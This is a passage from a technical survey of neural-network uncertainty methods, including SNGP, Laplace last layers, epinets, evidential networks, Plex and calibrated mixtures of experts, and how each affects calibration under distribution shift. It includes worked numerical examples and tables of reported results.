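The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes a network less confident about inputs far from its training data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced it as two changes to an ordinary network.

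The first change keeps the hidden layers from removing the distance between different inputs. An ordinary network can map an unfamiliar image to almost the same internal representation as a familiar one, and then no output layer can distinguish them. In many modern networks, each layer adds a learned adjustment to its input. Spectral normalisation limits how much that adjustment can change when the input changes. If the adjustment changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of change in the input, one layer can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs by at most 10 percent. After ten such layers, two inputs that started 10 units apart are between 3.5 and 25.9 units apart.

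The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which gives each logit a variance as well as a mean. The new layer passes the internal representation through fixed random cosine functions and learns only how to weight their outputs. It also builds up a precision matrix, which records how much training data lies in each direction of the space of those outputs. Variance is low in directions with plenty of data. With only one direction, for example, precision might start at 1 and rise by 0.25 with each training example. After 100 examples it would be 26, and the variance, which is its inverse, would fall from 1 to about 0.04.

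For two classes, if m is the mean logit and s² its variance, the usual approximation for the resulting probability is

sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8)),

where the sigmoid function is the two-class version of softmax. With m = 3, the probability is 95 percent when the variance is zero, 79 percent when it is 10 and 62 percent when it is 100. The square root acts like a temperature that varies from input to input. An ordinary temperature is the same for every input, so it cannot lower confidence on distant inputs alone.

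However, the variances may still be wrong, because they depend on an assumption about how fast confidence should fall with distance. The two-worlds argument applies to this assumption as to any other. Measuring distance also doesn't help detect a shift in which the inputs stay familiar but their labels change, as in the pneumonia outbreak.

SNGP needs only one pass through the network, plus a small amount of extra computation for the variance. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later version of the work, describes the aim as a simple, practical baseline rather than a closer approximation to an exact Gaussian process.

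### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian last layer is a smaller change because it puts a probability distribution over only the final layer's weights. Engineers can add one after ordinary training with the Laplace approximation, which centres a bell curve on the trained weights. The curve is narrow in directions where changing the weights would quickly worsen the fit to the data, and wide where it would make little difference.

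Kristiadi and colleagues (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed what this does to the runaway confidence that Hein and colleagues proved. Far from the data, the final hidden features φ of a ReLU network grow in proportion to distance. The mean logit is μᵀφ, where μ is the centre of the bell curve, so it grows in proportion too. The logit's standard deviation, √(φᵀΣφ), where Σ is the curve's covariance matrix, also grows in proportion. In the formula for the probability, one growing quantity divides another, and the ratio levels off. Its size can never exceed

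‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8),

where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and λ is the smallest variance in any direction.

The earlier example had a logit that rose by 0.5 per unit of distance. The table adds uncertainty about that slope.

| Distance | Ordinary network | Slope uncertain by 0.25 | Slope uncertain by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 72% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 94% | 82% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 95% | 83% |
| Limit | 100% | 96% | 83% |

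The last layer keeps confidence below 100 percent but does not bring it down to 50 percent. If the network is right only half the time on unfamiliar inputs, a limit of 96 percent still allows it to be far too confident. Lowering the limit requires a wider distribution over the weights, which can also reduce confidence on familiar inputs.

According to Papamarkou and colleagues, the Laplace approximation adds no computation during training and afterwards takes about as much as a few more passes through the data. They also note that it describes only one of the many regions of weights that fit the data, that its result depends on how the network is parameterized, and that sampling weights from it can make the network underconfident.

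Miani traces that last problem to a mismatch between the bell curve and the weight changes that don't affect a network's predictions on its training data. Suppose a model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The data then determine a but not b. Miani's method would hold a fixed and vary b, so predictions would stay the same for inputs like the training data but vary widely for inputs with a large x₂. A real network has far too many weights for such changes to be found directly, so much of the thesis concerns fast ways to approximate them. Miani reports state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar inputs for large models, though a method can rank inputs by familiarity without producing calibrated probabilities.

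### Epinets and evidential networks

Epinets, which researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2021, can represent the difference between the two coins directly. An epinet is a small network attached to a large one. It takes the large network's internal features and a random number or vector z, called the index, and adds its output to the large network's logits. Each value of z gives slightly different predictions, much like a member of an ensemble, but the large network only has to run once for all of them.

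To forecast several outcomes together, the system holds z fixed, multiplies the probabilities of the separate outcomes, and then averages the products over z. For the coin with two identical sides, the system might predict heads with certainty for half the values of z and tails for the other half. The average probability of heads on one toss is then 0.5. The probability of heads on both of two tosses is (1 × 1 + 0 × 0)/2 = 0.5, which is correct. Averaging each toss first and then multiplying would give 0.25, the answer for a fair coin.

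An epinet also contains a small random network that stays fixed during training. The trainable part learns to cancel this network's effect where there is training data, so predictions for different values of z agree there but can differ elsewhere.

Better joint forecasts may not improve calibration as Guo and colleagues define it, because their definition concerns one prediction at a time. Both coins have the same probability of heads on a single toss, so a perfect epinet and an ordinary network would have the same expected calibration error (ECE) on single tosses. An epinet improves calibration only if its prediction, averaged over z, is also less confident where the ordinary network is overconfident.

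Evidential networks are designed to represent ignorance in a single pass, without random input. For each class, the network outputs a number that acts like a count of past observations. With two classes, counts of 5 and 5 give the same 50 percent probability as counts of 500 and 500, but represent much less evidence. The counts define a distribution over possible probabilities, which narrows as the total count grows.

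The difficulty is that nobody can label an example with the correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn it from ordinary labels. In a common form of the training, the loss for two classes is

(y − p)² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1),

where y is the label, p the average probability and S the total count. For a fair coin, p should be 0.5. The second term is then about 0.023 when S is 10 and 0.00025 when S is 1,000. A higher count always lowers the loss, whether the training data contain ten tosses or ten million. Developers add a penalty to stop the counts from growing without limit, but then the strength of the penalty helps determine how much ignorance the network reports.

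The estimate therefore may not track what the network doesn't know. The review *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) cites evidential networks along with a paper whose title is a question about whether they represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The counts are also outputs of an ordinary network, and nothing in this loss specifically makes them low far from the training data.

### What each part of Plex contributed

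In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of such components at scale. They added components to vision transformers with 22 to 325 million parameters and to T5 language models with 77 to 880 million. They pretrained some of the vision models on up to 4 billion images. For the language models, they started from existing pretrained versions and added the components only during fine-tuning.

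Plex's vision and language models both use BatchEnsemble, in which ensemble members share most of their weights, in some later layers. The language models also have an SNGP-style Gaussian-process output layer. The vision models instead have a heteroscedastic layer, which estimates how noisy the labels are for each input. This noise is aleatoric uncertainty, so an improvement from this layer does not support the claim that networks need a separate representation of epistemic uncertainty.

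Plex reduced ECE by roughly 3 percentage points on average compared with plain models, both on shifted images and on language tasks. Two of the six "shifted" image datasets contain ordinary test images with a spread of human labels, so they test ambiguity more than shift. The vision models' calibration also improved with model size and with a larger pretraining dataset.

A test on retina scans from a different country and different equipment helps separate the contributions. The task was to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. The models trained from scratch were the best from earlier work on uncertainty methods. They used a ResNet-50, which is much smaller than the large vision transformers.

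| Model | Log loss, original country | Log loss, new country | Accuracy, new country (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network from scratch | 0.29 | 1.07 | 86.8 |
| Best ensemble from scratch | 0.25 | 0.92 | 87.6 |
| Plain, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.32 | 0.59 | 87.2 |
| Plex, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.28 | 0.44 | 88.4 |
| Plain, pretrained on JFT | 0.30 | 0.49 | 85.5 |
| Plex, pretrained on JFT | 0.28 | 0.45 | 88.8 |

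ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet, and JFT is a much larger set of web images. In the new country, the plain pretrained models had far lower log loss than small networks with uncertainty methods. The plain model pretrained on JFT was less accurate than the best single network trained from scratch, so its lower log loss must have come from better probabilities. Adding the components to the pretrained models reduced log loss by a further 0.15 and 0.04. Size and pretraining together therefore accounted for most of the reduction in log loss here, but the components still helped.

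Not every component helped, though. When models could abstain from diagnosing the scans with the most uncertain predictions, the Gaussian-process layer alone was slightly less accurate than a plain model in the new country (89.4 against 89.5 percent, averaged over abstention rates). It was also less accurate on scans of more severe disease than any in the training data (93.6 against 94.4 percent). The heteroscedastic layer did better than the plain model on both tests.

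Size also mattered more than components for detecting images from outside the training classes. In one test, models trained on ImageNet had to distinguish its photographs from pictures of places. AUROC rose from 0.773 for the smallest Plex model to 0.831 for the largest, while a plain model of the largest size scored 0.828. In another test, models had to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. The smallest Plex model scored 0.864, the largest scored 0.954, and the plain large model scored 0.929.

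The language results are the strongest evidence that components built to represent uncertainty do better than scale alone. Plex with 250 million parameters was better calibrated on average than a plain model with 880 million. The tests included a natural-language inference task whose examples contain misleading word overlap, and rare kinds of request to a chatbot. Tran and colleagues found that on datasets with misleading surface patterns, the uncertainty methods improved calibration, but model size had no consistent effect on it.

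Moving up one model size takes about four times as much computation, whereas BatchEnsemble adds little. So on these tests, a structural method beat a plain model that used more compute. An ordinary ensemble uses compute less efficiently, since one larger model tended to outperform four smaller ones combined.

It is less certain that the components outperform the best a plain model could do. Tran and colleagues tested the models' confidences without recalibration. If the plain 880-million-parameter model was simply overconfident in general, fitting a temperature to familiar data might have removed much of the difference with very little computation. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* found that on CIFAR-10 the method behaved much like a single network, so part of its benefit in Plex may depend on the setting.

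The components' relative advantage did not shrink as model size increased over the range tested. The plain version was often best at detecting its own errors on chatbot requests among the smallest language models, but Plex was generally better among the medium and large ones. This is some evidence against scale soon making such components unnecessary, though the largest of these models is very small by today's standards.

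### A Gaussian-process layer under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether a structural output layer can repair the calibration of large pretrained image models. They used 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial imagery, seven on everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. Without changing the encoders' weights, they trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features, using four datasets of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

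Accuracy fell from 84 percent on clear images to 34 percent under moderate cloud and 15 percent under the heaviest cloud, and the classifiers became badly overconfident. Under moderate cloud, encoders trained on satellite or aerial imagery had an average ECE of 0.400. A temperature fitted to clear images left it almost unchanged, at 0.403. Ensembles of five linear classifiers helped somewhat, but their members shared one encoder and could differ only in how they used its features.

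Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud and left accuracy about the same. But ECE tripled on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

The calibration gap makes this trade look better than it was. Suppose ECE under cloud falls from 0.40 to 0.20 while ECE on clear images rises from 0.036 to 0.108. The gap then falls by about three quarters, from 0.364 to 0.092, although ECE under cloud has only halved, because calibration on clear images has become worse.

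Raising a plain classifier's temperature would involve the same kind of trade-off, making it less confident on clear images and less overconfident under cloud. To test whether the Gaussian process did more than this, researchers could raise the plain classifier's temperature until its ECE on clear images was also 0.108, then compare the two models under cloud. Only a remaining difference would show that the Gaussian process had responded to the clouds themselves.

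The Gaussian process's design may have limited its performance. Lehmann and colleagues first tried a version that measures similarity by distance, but it fitted unreliably for several encoders, so they switched to a linear version, which is mathematically a Bayesian last layer. Its variance depends on the size and direction of the features, and does not rise simply because an image is far from the training examples.

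The encoders may be a deeper obstacle, because an output layer can react to a shift only if the features change, and the features from encoders trained on satellite and aerial imagery changed relatively little. Under corruption, these encoders averaged about 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the arrangement of images in feature space is unchanged, compared with 0.61 for encoders trained on everyday photographs. They also made more highly confident errors on images whose features had moved more than usual (14 percent of the test images, compared with 6 percent).

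SNGP's constraint on the hidden layers addresses this problem, but engineers can't impose it on a frozen encoder. Lehmann and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational. One encoder, Panopticon, made the fewest confident errors of this kind even though its features changed little. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training, so the type of pretraining imagery may not be the cause.

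### Experts, adapters and probes

Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each input to only some of the model's subnetworks, called experts. Models are built this way mainly to add parameters without using all of them on every input. But the router's scores for the experts, and differences between the experts' outputs, can also signal uncertainty.

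*Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) uses these signals to set the number of experts for each input, keeping the average at four. The experts are small LoRA adapters. The router scores them more evenly on harder and more ambiguous inputs, so the method uses more experts for those inputs. Accuracy on the shifted data was 53.1 percent, compared with 50.3 percent when every input used four experts. This is a rare comparison at equal average compute, but it does not show better calibration under shift, only higher accuracy.

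*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) measures calibration under shift. It applies a Bayesian method to already fine-tuned experts without adding parameters. The model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, was trained on science questions from OpenBookQA and then tested on other datasets. Its ECE was 0.030 on a set of sentences with two possible completions and 0.072 on harder science questions, the lowest of any method compared. Its log loss on the two-choice sentences was 0.5, compared with 0.69 for giving both options 50 percent, so its good calibration there did not come just from assigning near-even probabilities. The result covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether a larger plain model would have done as well.

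Simpler components, such as Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) predictor and Hager and colleagues' probes, use a language model's internal state to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Their mixed results suggest that these components are themselves vulnerable to distribution shift, because the signs of error they rely on may look different on a new task.

### Why reliable experts can form an unreliable mixture

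Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* that whether a mixture of reliable experts is itself reliable depends on the routing. In hard routing, each input goes to one expert. If a mathematics expert and a history expert are both calibrated on the questions they receive, a test with more mathematics changes only how often each one answers, so the mixture stays calibrated.

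Soft routing takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, so different combinations can produce the same forecast. Suppose one kind of question gets predictions of 90 and 50 percent with equal weights, and another gets 80 and 40 percent with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Both forecasts are 70 percent. If the event happens 80 percent of the time for the first kind and 60 percent for the second, the mixture is calibrated as long as the two kinds are equally common. If the second becomes three times as common as the first, the event happens 65 percent of the time, but the forecast is still 70 percent.

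Wong and colleagues prove that a soft mixture stays calibrated under every such change in proportions only if it is calibrated separately for each combination of the router's weights and the experts' predictions. Calibrating each expert does not ensure this. The earlier example of sharp and grainy photographs showed the same weakness, but here the router creates the groups.

Wong and colleagues tested image and text classifiers with four experts. The table gives ECE on data that differ from the training data. The first row covers pictures that people found hard to label, and the second covers online comments that mention demographic groups. For the other four rows, the models were trained on three styles of image and tested on a fourth. "Robust" and "Filtered" are two training objectives that they propose.

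| Test data | Single network | Plain mixture | Calibrated experts | Robust | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pictures | 0.276 | 0.281 | 0.262 | 0.074 | 0.122 |
| Comments | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Photographs | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Art | 0.128 | 0.141 | 0.119 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Cartoons | 0.166 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| Sketches | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.190 | 0.033 | 0.065 |

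The plain mixture was slightly worse calibrated than a single network on five of the six tests, and calibrating each expert separately made little difference. Changing the training objective improved calibration much more. Higher accuracy cannot explain this improvement, because accuracy often fell. On art, for example, accuracy was 76.7 percent for the plain mixture and 69.2 percent with the Robust objective.

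The Robust objective gives extra weight to the examples the model does worst on. An example with loss L gets a weight proportional to exp(ηL), where η sets the strength. With η = 1, an example whose loss is higher than another's by 2 counts about 7.4 times as much. The Filtered objective applies this extra weighting only to examples where the experts disagree or where the mixture does worse than its best expert, and keeps the ordinary loss for all examples.

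Weighting by loss also makes a model less confident. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on inputs it cannot tell apart. The ordinary log loss is lowest at a confidence of 90 percent, but with η = 1 the Robust objective is lowest at just under 70 percent. This may explain why the Robust mixture had an ECE of 0.090 on the full set of pictures, compared with 0.055 for the plain mixture. Some of its success under shift may again come from starting out underconfident.

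Temperature scaling helps separate the two effects. After Wong and colleagues applied it, the Robust mixture's ECE on ambiguous pictures rose from 0.074 to 0.115, as it would if the original underconfidence had been offsetting the effect of the shift, but the plain mixture's ECE was still higher, at 0.262. The Robust mixture's confidence also fell as human agreement on the label fell, while the plain mixture's stayed at about 90 percent. The new objective therefore seems to have taught the network something about which pictures were difficult.

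These results support the view that training matters more than structure, but Wong and colleagues' main comparisons do not test the Robust objective on a single network. The objective uses only the loss on each example, so it would work there too. If a single network improved just as much, the experts would be unnecessary for calibration.

Wong and colleagues expect soft mixtures of experts to remain fragile at larger sizes, because more experts can form more combinations. Their theorem covers systems that average the experts' final probabilities, so it does not apply directly to large language models, whose experts usually sit inside the network and exchange internal signals.

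### The missing comparisons

Of these methods, only Plex was better calibrated than a plain model that used more compute, in tests that included shifted data. To credit Plex's components with that result, researchers would have to correct both models for general overconfidence in the same way, for example by fitting a temperature to familiar data, and then test them again. For methods that give up some calibration on familiar inputs to improve it under shift, they could also make the plain model equally cautious on familiar inputs before comparing the two.

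Uncertainty components should be compared with other simple methods besides temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues got their most robust results for single image classifiers by adding a few unrelated images to the calibration data. An output layer that needs more compute and is harder to fit should have to perform better than this method. For language models, the natural comparison is with a training reward for accurate confidence. CALIBER, which uses such a reward, greatly reduced calibration error on tests outside its training task without any uncertainty component. None of the tests described here compares an uncertainty component with a calibration reward on the same language model.

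It is also unclear how the advantage of these components changes with model size. Plex covers three sizes of each model, and the largest has fewer than a billion parameters. If the advantage kept growing with size, the case for changing the architecture would be much stronger. The advantage would shrink if larger plain models began to adjust their confidence on unfamiliar inputs without such components. Testing this would require comparing plain models of several sizes with matching models that have the components, under the controls set out earlier.
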